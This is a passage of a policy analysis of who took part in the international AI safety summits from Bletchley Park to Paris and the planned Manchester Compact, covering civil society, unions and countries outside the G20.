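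Guests also risk appearing to endorse a summit's format by attending. In a press release before the summit, the UK government cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's attendance as a sign of the delegates' "depth of expertise". If the institute had then said nothing, its presence would have counted in favour of a format it thought too narrow. It made that harder by publishing a dissent while the summit was still going on. However, the guests could not make the unions' case for them. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, one of the five individuals, complained that the main discussions left out the workers who label data for AI systems, but she was there as a researcher, and those workers had not chosen her to speak for them.

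### Was the expertise too narrow?

In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the policy researcher Trisha Ray described the summit's non-governmental guest list as homogeneous and crowded with European and American research institutions, many of which received money from large technology companies. They blamed an "opaque process" in which these guests learned they would take part a month or less before the summit. Such short notice favours institutions that have staff ready to send. Hall and Ray also thought the agenda made the problem worse.

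Two universities collected comments from their researchers afterwards. The comments give the arguments in some detail, but they are not surveys. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Brent Mittelstadt said that a decade of research on the ethics and regulation of AI was "effectively being ignored". The management scholar Mari Sako noted that scientific communities and professional associations, whose informal norms affect how people build and use AI, were not explicitly involved. John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, wanted serious democratic participation instead of a process dominated by "technocratic elites".

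*King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023) contains similar objections. Juan Grigera, who works on international development, criticised the absence of affected workers and communities in nearly the same words as the open letter. Steven Jiawei Hai wanted universities and research organisations to have a bigger role, and said that start-ups and smaller firms had no part in the detailed discussions. This last claim goes too far, because the attendee list included start-ups, and young companies such as Mistral and Inflection AI took part in the testing session on the second day.

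Researchers' views of the summit did not split clearly by discipline. Peta Masters, from the science and engineering faculty at King's, thought developers were exaggerating the powers and dangers of their products to keep control of later decisions. Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of international development, welcomed the summit and its programme for poorer countries. Raquel Iniesta, who teaches statistics at King's, said the summit had exceeded expectations for a first meeting and that bringing governments, scientists, industry and civil society together was the right approach.

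#### Which disciplines were there

The attendee list names institutions and not people, so it allows only rough judgments. The University of Virginia, for example, could have sent a philosopher or an engineer.

Social science was clearly represented on the list, which included the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect people and society, and Nelson's Institute for Advanced Study. According to the chairs' summaries from the UK government, the scientists' roundtable concluded that research on AI safety should use "multiple methodologies, including social science". None of the other summaries mentions social science by name.

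It is harder to judge how well law was represented. Harvard's Berkman Center, which began in the university's law school, was on the list, and Schaake's roundtable discussed how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. But there was no lawyers' association, and the law firm Allen & Overy reports in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that no regulators attended. The British regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance took part through their joint forum in the AI Fringe, a separate series of events around the summit. The absence of regulators from the summit itself was a real gap, because many of the critics wanted existing law enforced first, and regulators would have known how hard that was.

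The humanities had only one obvious institutional representative, the British Academy, which is the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Writers, musicians and other artists had none, and Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that the creative industries were bitterly disappointed at their exclusion.

Labour studies was the least represented field. No institution on the list specialises in work and employment, and none of the eleven roundtable summaries from the two days mentions jobs, workers or unions, though several mention skills. At the AI and Society Forum, Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, described how employers use AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She proposed that unions and employers govern this use through collective agreements, which they can adapt to each workplace and revise quickly. The published summaries do not include this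 worked-out alternative to both voluntary pledges and legislation.

#### How a topic selects its experts

Some critics thought the guest list mattered less than the choice of subject. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argues that an emphasis on frontier risks affects who gets attention and therefore power. Once the host defines the problem as misuse and loss of control, the relevant knowledge is how to build, test and secure very large models. Most people with that knowledge work for developers, a few specialised research groups or security agencies. Someone who has spent ten years studying automated welfare decisions knows a great deal about AI but little about whether the next model could help to make a weapon, so the organisers can leave that person out without any prejudice against the discipline.

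The list for the summit on frontier AI included the British Academy, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, none of which exists to study catastrophic risk. The topic was therefore not the only factor in who was included, and the claim that the summit had no room for social research is false.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. Mittelstadt, the Oxford Internet Institute's director of research, blamed the neglect of existing research on the decision to focus on frontier AI and define safety narrowly. His institute had a place at the summit, but he did not think its kind of work had affected the outcome. The Ada Lovelace Institute was also a guest and signed the communiqué. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, from the British Academy and the national academies for science, engineering and medicine, was more diplomatic. It welcomed the summit's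 progress, added that AI was "not solely a technical matter" and called for all the academies' disciplines to work on it together. Two of the four academies, those for engineering and medicine, were not on the attendee list.

The agenda was also less fixed than critics sometimes implied. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome (*Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*) that the government's original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity. As feedback came in over the summer, it widened to include subjects such as misinformation. Outside pressure changed part of the agenda before the summit began, although most of the people who applied it were never invited.

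### How the organisers and their supporters replied

The UK government's main answer was that it had consulted people in other ways. In its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, it acknowledged that attendance was limited and said it had therefore welcomed outside views, including on subjects well beyond frontier AI. Michelle Donelan made the same argument in reply to Brennan, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She said the summit lasted only two days and was about frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She and other ministers had held separate roundtables with the creative industries. Brennan had called a planned roundtable of this kind a "sop" because the technology platforms would not be there. He had a point, since a minister may listen to a musician's grievance at such a meeting, but the musician cannot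 question the company that used the music.

A second defence was that frontier risks had no other forum. Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Bletchley Park was the first international meeting of its kind. He also rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks, because the models that worried him were due in 2024. An EU official, however, told PoliticsHome that the G7's work had seemed to cover the subject well enough. The official also thought the summit would bring in new countries. Clifford's argument is still the best one for the summit's focus. It justifies spending most of the time on frontier AI and explains why a biosecurity specialist might take precedence over an expert on credit scoring.

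It is a weaker argument against inviting unions, because the organisers had already accepted bias and inequality as subjects for the summit and had no obvious reason to treat the effects on employment differently.

The third reply was that a first meeting had to be small. The UK government had presented the summit as the start of a continuing conversation. Tino Cuéllar, who chaired one of the roundtables, praised it as "a first-of-its-kind meeting" that had brought officials, company executives and civil society leaders together (Cuéllar, 2023). Ciaran Martin argued that the alternative was no summit, and that critics should not reject a good summit because it was imperfect.

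Martin may be right that a much larger event would never have happened in the time available, but the unions needed only one place. The International Trade Union Confederation could have represented workers in 167 countries and territories with a single delegate, and the organisers had already exceeded their target of 100 people by about fifty. Patients, artists, teachers, consumers and disabled people could also have asked for one place each, and admitting them would have given the next five groups a good case too, so the host had to set a limit somewhere. That limit explains why many deserving groups were absent, but not why three of the entries were parts of Oxford University and none was a union.

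Some people at the summit accepted this criticism. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digital affairs, told Computer Weekly that she would like to see trade unions and more diverse communities involved in future.

### Left out of the room, the agenda or the text

People can be left out of a summit because they have no seat, their subject has no session, or their concern does not reach the published documents. These do not always go together. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, covered present harms much more broadly than the summit's agenda did. Donelan told MPs that the countries had agreed in it on human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, among other things. Tasioulas thought that they had stretched "safety" to cover nearly every value, and hoped that this was an admission that the original framing had been too narrow. However, general words in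 a declaration commit a government to little, and the most specific undertaking of the two days, on testing, was about frontier models.

The table applies this distinction to each charge. The judgments about text rely partly on the roundtable summaries, which are short, so a concern missing from them may still have come up in discussion.

| Charge | Room | Agenda | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event was closed | Yes: invitation only, with no press at the roundtables | Partly: the host set it, but widened it after outside feedback | Partly: the host published summaries without speakers' names |
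| Workers were marginalised | Yes: no union on the list | Yes: Camrose said that the summit was not focused on their rights | Yes, in the roundtable summaries: no mention of jobs, workers or unions |
| Affected communities were marginalised | Largely: a few advocates attended | Partly: one roundtable dealt with effects on society | No: the summaries and declaration cover rights and fairness |
| Companies dominated | Partly: few civil society guests on day two | Unproven: companies had access, but no document shows that they set the agenda | Yes, for the testing statement: it names developers and no civil society group |
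| Speculative risks came before present harms | No: prominent critics of present harms attended | Largely: most of the first day was about frontier AI | No, for the declaration; yes, for the testing statement |
| Expertise was too narrow | Partly: social science was present, the humanities were thin, and regulators and labour bodies were absent | Largely: the topic favoured technical and security knowledge | Partly: one summary calls for social science |

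## Countries outside the G20

The open letters of 2023 dealt mainly with groups the UK had left out of the Bletchley summit, but most of the world's governments were also absent.

### Who endorsed the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the UK, beneath the text of the declaration. Thirteen of the countries do not belong to the G20.

| Group | Countries |
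|---|---|
| G20 members that endorsed (15) | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| Non-members that endorsed (13) | Chile, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |
| G20 countries missing from the list (4) | Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa |

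The African Union, which had joined the G20 less than two months earlier, is also missing. The UK did not publish its invitations, so it is unclear whether Argentina, Mexico and South Africa declined or were not invited. The UK is very unlikely to have invited Russia, which was then twenty months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The World Bank at the time classed eight of the thirteen non-members as high-income, including Chile and the United Arab Emirates, and four as lower-middle-income: Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Ukraine. Rwanda was the only endorser from the Bank's low-income group, which then had 26 countries.

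Three of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), as did two of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean (Brazil and Chile). No country in Central Asia or the Pacific islands endorsed it. The UK government announced that the endorsers came "from across the globe", and they did include at least one country from every inhabited continent.

The UK government's attendee list, issued the day before the summit, also comes to 28 countries including the UK, but it has New Zealand instead of Chile. New Zealand's later endorsement raised the number of endorsing countries from 28 to 29.

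The declaration has no separate list of signatures. It names "the countries represented", so governments endorsed the text by coming to Bletchley Park. International organisations did not endorse it simply by attending. The United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD were on the attendee list, but the European Union was the only such body to endorse the declaration.

### One state in seven, six people in ten

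The original 28 countries made up 14.5% of the United Nations' 193 members. A more generous count would add the 21 EU member states represented only by the European Union, bringing the total to 49, or about 25%.

A week after the summit, British ministers described the same group differently, saying in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the 28 governments represented "a majority of the world's population and economy". This is also correct, because countries differ so much in size. On UN estimates for 2023, India and China alone had a little over a third of the world's people. Adding the United States, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Japan and the Philippines takes the total past half, and all 28 countries together had about 61%. The claim about the economy is even safer, since the United States and China alone produce about two fifths of the world's output.

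The population figure depends heavily on India and China. The other 26 countries had about a quarter of the world's people. More than three billion people lived in the 165 UN member states that did not endorse, including Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mexico, each with over 100 million.

The ministers' statement addressed how many people live under a government that has accepted the text, and population is the better measure of that. It is a poor measure of how many governments had a say in the text, because India's minister does not speak for Bangladesh, however large India's population is. The statement is misleading only if someone cites it to show how many governments had a say.

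The group shrank again on the summit's second day. Of the ten countries the UK government names in its statement on safety testing, Singapore was the only one outside the G20.

### Counts across several initiatives

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, looked at seven AI initiatives in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, or 61%, were party to none of them, and that only seven countries were party to all of them. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement from Seoul.

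The second number is not very informative because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have been in all of them. The figure of 118 is more robust, but it also depends on how the advisory body counted. The body did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It also left out regional initiatives and everything done within the UN, where all members can take part. Some of the 118 states missing from the smaller groups had adopted AI principles elsewhere.

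The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 compares 40 selected countries, only 6 of which had signed all five of the international declarations it examined. This count does not distinguish countries that signed four declarations from those that signed none, and the sample leaves out about four fifths of the world's states. The result is still useful alongside the UN figure because it suggests that incomplete participation is common even among countries selected for comparison.

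### Could the absent states have changed anything?

The best argument for leaving most countries out is that they have no power over AI developers. A government can inspect a developer, delay a release or prosecute an executive if the company is in its territory, but Rwanda can do none of this to OpenAI. If ministers want to agree on when a company must stop training a dangerous model, delegations from countries without a developer take up time and cannot enforce the agreement.

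Okolo and Raji (2026), who want wider participation, report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, and that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. They call this concentration unjust. But if it is as strong as they say, an agreement between very few governments would cover most frontier AI development.

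However, the argument would also exclude most of the G20. The developers at the second day's meeting were all American except France's Mistral and Google DeepMind, the London-based arm of Google. China had developers of its own. On a strict reading, only the United States, France, the United Kingdom and China had a claim to be there. Italy, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia had no stronger claim than Kenya, so size and alliances must have counted as well.

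In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) dispute the premise that countries in the Global South are bystanders to AI risk. They accept for the sake of argument that very capable AI with the wrong goals could cause a global catastrophe, and ask whether these countries could affect the odds, a subject on which most research had looked at the United States, China and Europe. They make four claims, three about how companies build and use models and one about diplomacy.

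Training a very capable model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and a government has authority over any supercomputer or data centre on its soil. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of which were on the Top500 list of the world's fastest. If a developer trained its next model in a country with this kind of computing capacity, or rented data centres there, local rules would matter.

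Another claim is that governments in the Global South can regulate part of AI training if companies keep hiring workers there to rate models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these ratings to train a model to give answers that people rate highly.

Another claim concerns models that anyone can download. A group in any country can train such a model further (fine-tuning) and might make it dangerous. The original developer can't take the model back, so the government of the country where the group works is then best placed to intervene.

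These countries have often changed international rules by reframing the debate. In talks on intellectual property, they insisted that public health mattered more than patents. In climate talks, some argued that a fast move away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that the same governments might resist any limit on highly capable AI if they decided it was essential to their development.

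Some of these claims are weaker than others. Being on the Top500 list does not mean that a machine could train a frontier model, and a company that dislikes one country's labour rules can hire raters in another. The paper's main examples also give weak support to the case for the absent states, because all three countries were already taking part. India and Brazil are in the G20, and Singapore had a place in the smallest meeting at Bletchley Park.

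The point about downloadable models applies much more widely, to any country with skilled programmers and enough computing power. It leads to the argument from compliance. Abungu and colleagues open their paper by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". If this is even partly right, a rule needs the cooperation of governments of countries without AI developers, and they are more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write. There is no direct evidence for this last claim in the case of AI, because no summit has produced a binding rule.

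Large markets give some non-members another kind of influence. Nigeria's House of Representatives moved four combined AI bills past their second reading in December 2024, and one of them would require risk assessments and impose penalties. A company that wants customers in a country of more than 200 million people would have to take such rules into account. But Okolo and Raji find that this bill lacks the detailed legal and technical requirements it needs to work. A country the size of Rwanda could not bargain this way.

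### Reasons that do not depend on power

Much of the case for including the absent states is that people usually get a say in decisions that affect them, even if they cannot block the outcome. Okolo and Raji describe countries that import AI systems trained mostly on data from elsewhere, which work badly with local conditions and customs. These countries have little choice because they lack the money and computing power to build their own.

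It is harder to say how exposed the poorest countries are to AI. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite, so most cannot be using a chatbot. They may still be affected if a foreign employer automates their work or if their government uses a faulty system to distribute aid. Pollution from the mines that supply metals for electronics can also harm people without internet access.

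Officials from these countries also know about risks that others overlook. In July 2024 the African Union released an AI strategy that sorts risks into four groups: environmental harm, faults in the systems such as bias, structural effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of native knowledge. The European Union's law grades systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable, while the African strategy focuses more on what is harmed. It lists electronic waste and the water used by data centres among the dangers of AI. The Bletchley Declaration mentions the climate and biodiversity only as areas where AI can help. If more African delegations had taken part, somebody would have had reason to object to that sentence, though it might have stayed the same.

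Leaving countries out also raises a question of legitimacy. Okolo, who was one of the critical guests at Bletchley Park, and Raji point to the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt the EU's rules because its market is so large. Governments may thus end up following a text they had no part in. The Bletchley Declaration was not legally binding, but its endorsers claimed to be acting "for the good of all", and 165 UN members were not among them.

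These arguments support different levels of participation. Local knowledge is most useful while the host is setting the agenda, months before the summit. The compliance argument supports giving countries a role in drafting, or at least in endorsement. Neither argument requires 193 ministers at every roundtable, and a small technical session on how to test a model for biological risks might lose little without most of them. A government's presence also does not guarantee that its people have a say, since a minister may ignore the workers who rate AI answers in his own capital as much as any foreign company does.

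### What a small delegation is up against

For a government invited to a summit, officials who understand AI are harder to find than money for the air fare. The same two or three people may also handle telecommunications, data protection and the country's own AI policy. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of the world's top AI talent moves abroad, and companies in rich countries pay salaries that a ministry in a poor country cannot match.

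At Bletchley Park, four roundtables ran at a time. A minister with one adviser could follow two of them by splitting up, but then each had no one to consult, while a large delegation could cover all four and compare notes in the evening. Countries that send small delegations are short of people throughout the year too, because someone has to read the papers and travel for each new summit or working group on AI.

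Travel costs are a bigger obstacle for charities and universities. If a trip to London costs £2,000, that is more than twice Rwanda's annual GDP per person, and a small organisation may have to choose between attending the summit and paying a researcher for several months.

Visas add delay and uncertainty. The UK requires them for visitors from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and the Philippines, but not for those from the United States, Japan or Switzerland. A decision normally takes about three weeks. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray say non-governmental guests had at most a month's notice in 2023. With that much notice, an invited expert from Nairobi would have had about a week to collect the documents. Ministers on official business usually have an easier time than the advisers and independent experts they would like to bring. Several proposals for reforming the summits include travel funds and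 help with visas, which would remove some of these obstacles.

The least visible barrier is the timing of summit declarations. The UK published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of its summit, so governments had settled the wording before most of the discussions took place. EU member states could comment on drafts of the Paris statement, but a country that first reads a text when its delegation arrives can only accept it or decline, and declining may look like a rejection of AI safety as a whole.

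It would help small states to prepare in groups. Officials from a dozen of them could divide up the sessions and share one set of comments. They would need a common position, and many countries have not yet worked out their own. Okolo and Raji counted only 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. These included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African countries at Bletchley Park. The others can now start from the African Union's strategy, but it came out eight months after that summit.

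### The Manchester Compact

The UK is preparing a second international agreement on AI safety, this time intending to use the G20. The UK, led by Andy Burnham since July 2026, will take over the group's presidency from the United States for 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates of the leaders' meeting as 27 and 28 November 2027, five months after the AI summit in Geneva.

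Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement that accompanied this, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
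- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

There is no draft agreement yet. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham told the MPs that the principles were meant to start a conversation and that the UK had no "monopoly on the wisdom", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He added that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, but did not say who would employ them or what would happen if they found a problem.

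#### Who would negotiate it

The G20's members would negotiate the Compact. Their leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, normally agree on a text by consensus before the leaders arrive, so any member can delay it.

All four G20 countries missing from the Bletchley Declaration would therefore have a claim to take part. But a host can still exclude a member, as President Trump did when he kept South Africa out of the Miami summit. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the American list adds Poland, which is not a member. The UK intends to restore South Africa's place, and Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) quotes South Africa's ambassador in Washington as saying that talks with London had already begun. Izvestia Ukraine's *Британія виключила участь птн в саміті G20 у Манчестері* (2026) reports that Burnham will not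 invite Vladimir Putin and that only lower-level Russian officials could come.

If AI summits were limited to G20 members, thirteen countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration would have no seat of their own. They include Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next two summits, and Singapore, which the UK included in the 2023 talks on testing.

Limiting the talks to the G20 would still bring together the members who disagree most, although a smaller group is supposed to make agreement easier. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. On 2 September the group issued a different document with a confusingly similar name. The text in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026) opens with productivity, industry and small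 businesses. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations with the European Union, the United States and China. He most needs the consent of those three, and leaving out countries such as Chile or Kenya does nothing to bring the three closer together.

Burnham discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the weekend before his announcement and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. He also mentioned conversations with other leaders but did not name them. The Prime Minister's Office has not named any government outside the G20 that it has consulted.

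#### How a non-member could take part

The most direct way for a country outside the G20 to take part is as a guest. G20 hosts usually invite a few extra countries, and India invited nine in 2023, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Nigeria and Singapore. Guests can speak, but the host chooses them, as it did at Bletchley Park. The UK has not announced any guests for Manchester. In August 2026 an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it planned to invite any leaders from Southern Africa. In her reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *G20* (2026), the minister mentioned only South Africa, saying that it is a full member and that the government looks forward to its full participation.

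African countries have a second route through the African Union, which takes part in the negotiations as a member of the G20. This is an improvement on 2023. The Cabinet Office writes that the G20 has two thirds of the world's population. That figure seems to predate the African Union's entry, since adding the rest of Africa would bring the total to nearly four fifths. But one delegation would have to speak for 55 countries, which must first agree among themselves. Their shared strategy will help them on jobs, bias and the environment. It will help less on the Compact's central subject, people losing control of AI, which is in none of the strategy's four groups of risks as Okolo and Raji summarise them.

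The European Union gives its smaller members a similar route. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain can influence the EU's position, and Spain also attends G20 summits as a permanent guest. But about 97 of the UN's 193 members have neither a G20 seat nor a regional body to represent them there. They include Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Colombia, the Philippines and every small island state in the Pacific and the Caribbean.

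The only option left to these countries is to endorse the Compact after the members have agreed it. New Zealand's example shows that late endorsement is possible, but it took almost a year, and by February 2025 no other country had followed. A country that endorses late also has to accept the text as it stands. The UK could make this easier by circulating a draft to non-members in the spring or presenting it to the governments in Geneva. It could also use the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every state. Neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the Cabinet Office mentions any such plan. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which might be valuable to governments without their own testing body but gives them no part in the negotiations.

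The UK may end up with something looser than a G20 agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and reports American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. If G20 members cannot agree, the UK could gather signatures from whichever governments accept the four principles. Singapore or Kenya could then join on the same terms as Canada, though the Compact would lose much of its value if the United States or China stayed out.

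## What changed when later summits admitted more participants

Participation widened at very different speeds in the summits after Bletchley Park. Almost the same group of countries attended the Seoul summit in May 2024. Over 100 countries took part in Paris in February 2025, and a year later members of the public could register for the New Delhi summit. Promises generally became vaguer as the summits grew, as would be expected if small meetings are better at getting firm promises, but much else changed at the same time.

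In the table, an asterisk marks a figure that comes from the host or that only the host could have counted. Endorsement counts don't need one because the published lists name every country.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 28 | At least 27 | Over 100* | About 118* |
| Total attendance | About 150* | – | Over 1,000* | 600,000* |
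| How non-state groups could take part | By invitation, in roundtables | By invitation, from the Bletchley list | Working groups and side events; the summit itself by invitation | Working groups, accredited sessions and open registration, but not on 19 February |
| Who set the agenda | UK | South Korea and the UK | France and India, with a steering committee | India, with seven working groups |
| Who endorsed the final text | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
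| Most specific commitment | Nine developers accept government testing of new models | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks by the next summit | Nine governments found a platform for public-interest AI | Voluntary platforms, such as one for sharing safety tools |

### Seoul: the same countries and more companies

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit together and kept the Bletchley format, with a small meeting for leaders and a larger one for ministers. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants took part, but the ministers' statement lists 27 countries and the European Union. Compared with the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the list adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. The hosts had invited China to the ministers' meeting, so a missing name does not prove that a country stayed away.

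The leaders met by video link, in the same group of ten countries and the EU that had discussed safety testing with Rishi Sunak. Lack of space, one of the British reasons for a short guest list in 2023, did not apply to a video call. The hosts could easily have added Kenya or Chile, but they left the group as it was, which suggests that they wanted a small circle of allies.

Company participation changed more. The nine developers at the Bletchley testing session were all Western, while the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. Velasco and colleagues call this the first genuinely global agreement among such a wide range of advanced AI companies. In 2023, Matt Clifford had thought the Chinese and Western sides had little to agree about, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the same text as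 OpenAI and Google.

The commitments were easy to check in one respect, because anyone could see whether a company had published a safety framework by the Paris summit. But they required less than the Bletchley agreement on government testing, because each company could choose its own thresholds, and this probably made it easier to collect sixteen signatures.

Civil society gained little. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had hoped for a different group of participants, but the hosts reused the invitation list. Companies were the only non-state guests to come away from Seoul with a text of their own.

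### Paris: wide preparation for an invited audience

France involved many more people in preparing its summit and co-chaired it with India. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes India as a member of the steering committee and all five working groups, and as co-chair of the group on global governance. India had no place in the leaders' session at Bletchley Park, but these roles let it work on the Paris programme for months.

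The steering committee met five times and gave the working groups general guidance. According to the press kit, it included some 40 countries and international institutions, plus representatives of universities, companies and civil society. The French Foreign Ministry puts the number of countries and institutions at about 30. The working groups, each led by a French envoy, prepared the summit's results. Their make-up varied a good deal. The group on trust in AI included more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, and the group on public-interest AI had over 200 people.

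A group of almost 40 people, including representatives of employers and workers, dealt with the future of work. The British government had left both the subject and the unions out of its summit. Once France made work one of its summit's themes, unions had an obvious claim to attend. Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of UNI Global Union, warned the Paris delegates that AI could become "yet another engine of inequality".

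The summit's wider programme included about 100 preparatory events in various countries, a public consultation, a scientific conference, a cultural weekend open to the public and, on the last day, more than 100 side events. Contacts made at summits sometimes led to practical projects. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025) traces ROOST, a project launched in Paris to provide free online safety tools, to a conversation at an earlier summit.

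The summit itself was still by invitation only. The French Presidency planned to choose more than a thousand people from companies and civil society "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". France at least published a criterion, which the UK never did, but it favours people who already support the host's programme.

#### What civil society said about access

Several groups found the main event much less open than the preparations. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, wrote on 5 February, five days before the opening, that nobody yet knew which organisations would be invited or how they could take part. That left a group in Nairobi or Asunción very little time to arrange a visa. Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and complained that the organisers had not helped human rights advocates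 who needed visas.

The digital rights organisation Access Now (2025) attended, as did some of its partners, particularly those in the EU. It regretted that the organisers had invited only a few civil society organisations, especially from the Global Majority, and had seemingly given technology companies priority on the platform. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, was one of the Latin American groups present and sent its executive director.

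Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, was more positive. It was an official participant and had a place on a panel about international governance. Many other groups told it that the tone differed markedly from the British and Korean summits, and it welcomed the diversity of civil society voices on panels and in workshops. But it acknowledged that such groups "may not hold the pen on drafting declarations" or sit in the room where leaders negotiate.

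Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness". She mostly cited the preparations, which included working groups with more than 700 people in total and a wide consultation of companies and civil society. The press kit also lists five civil society meetings, attended by more than 500 organisations. These figures are compatible with the complaints, because a group could spend six months in a working group and still not get into the Grand Palais, where the summit took place.

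Even the groups that were admitted arrived after governments had finished the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU delegations had voted to endorse it by 19:09 on 6 February. The next day, the Council circulated the wording as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with "XX" in place of the number of participating countries.

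Some non-state groups briefly appeared as endorsers. The early list in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes the AI company Hugging Face, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The version that the Canadian prime minister published names only countries and two regional bodies. Totals for Paris differ because the early list numbers 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so it has only 57. The later list reaches 58 by adding Cambodia.

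### Why the US and the UK did not endorse the Paris statement

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 endorsed the Paris statement. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States, though most of the attention went to the last two.

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained why the British government had not signed the declaration. According to the letter, the government had agreed with much of the text but had wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a fuller treatment of national security, including the challenge that AI poses to it. The UK had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute said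 it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The magazine concluded that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The German broadcaster DW reports that he left after speaking and missed Macron's closing address. Macron also wanted less red tape, but said some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI.

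Neither the British nor the American government publicly blamed the wider participation. Britain's complaint about vagueness fits the theory that larger groups produce weaker texts. However, the clearer language on governance that Britain wanted might well have made the statement even less acceptable to the United States, and the two would have disagreed just as much at a meeting of eleven.

### New Delhi: open to the public, except on 19 February

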